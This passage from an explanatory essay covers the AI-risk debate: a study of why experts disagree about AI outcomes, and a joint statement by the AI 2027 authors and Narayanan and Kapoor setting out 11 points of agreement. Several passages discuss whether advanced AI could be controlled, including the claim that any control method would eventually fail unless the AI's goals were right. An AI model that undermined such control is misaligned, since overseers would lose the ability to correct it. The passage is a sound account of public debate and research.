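Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both considered human extinction unacceptable. LeCun thought AI would improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thought that systems that rewrite themselves could never be made permanently safe, and that humanity would get no second chance.

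Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately, but deciding where two arguments diverge is harder. The 7,526 pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each used many times, so they provide much less independent evidence than 7,526 unrelated pairs would.

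Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make moral disagreement look rarer than it is. The models tried to fill in these premises, and 42.5% of the value judgements they recorded were unstated. The researchers also note that the adversarial collaboration led to a similar conclusion, although its participants had months to bring up their values. Still, the researchers studied only the reasons guests gave, which may differ from the guests' reasons for holding their views.

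The researchers' own vocabulary changed as well. A summary on the website of INSEAD, a business school, describes the earlier version of *Why They Disagree* as a comparison of "doomer" and "boomer" perspectives. The revised version mentions those words but classifies each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. This is more accurate because a person can hold several conclusions. The researchers had to discard 40 pairs in which the same guest had supplied both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion.

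Koçak and colleagues warn that a disagreement about causes and forecasts could "harden into conflicts of identity and value", which would be harder to settle with new evidence. Loaded labels might contribute to that, though the study did not examine their effect.

### The joint statement of November 2025

*AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander co-wrote, came out in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Each side then criticised the other at length. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it safely without first giving it the right goals. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained on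 their website of the same name as their paper why it was hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views.

Two months later, they and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July at which members of both groups had looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed to find any. They used "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply, and agreed on 11 points:

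1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI that arrived within the next decade would not be normal.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend.
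7. Present AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
8. Companies should be more open about safety, and independent auditors should check their models.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

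The two groups' agreement does not make these points true. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious after the mathematical results of 2026, even though a mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

The statement contains no names like "doomer" or "denialist", but good manners alone don't explain its success. The participants found that two opposed views of the long term lead to similar predictions for the next few years, and to many of the same policies. They did not report persuading each other. The *AI 2027* group did move its median dates for strong AGI, from between 2028 and 2031 to between 2030 and 2035, but attributed this to recent events and a better forecasting model. Five researchers at RAND took a similarly practical approach in March 2026. *Finding Common Ground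 in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposed turning the polarised debate into work on how people could live alongside AI and keep rival powers stable.

The remaining dispute was mostly about what would happen later. The *AI 2027* group thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, and that any method of controlling it would eventually fail unless its goals were right. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two groups said they were still working together on ways to measure which forecast was coming true.
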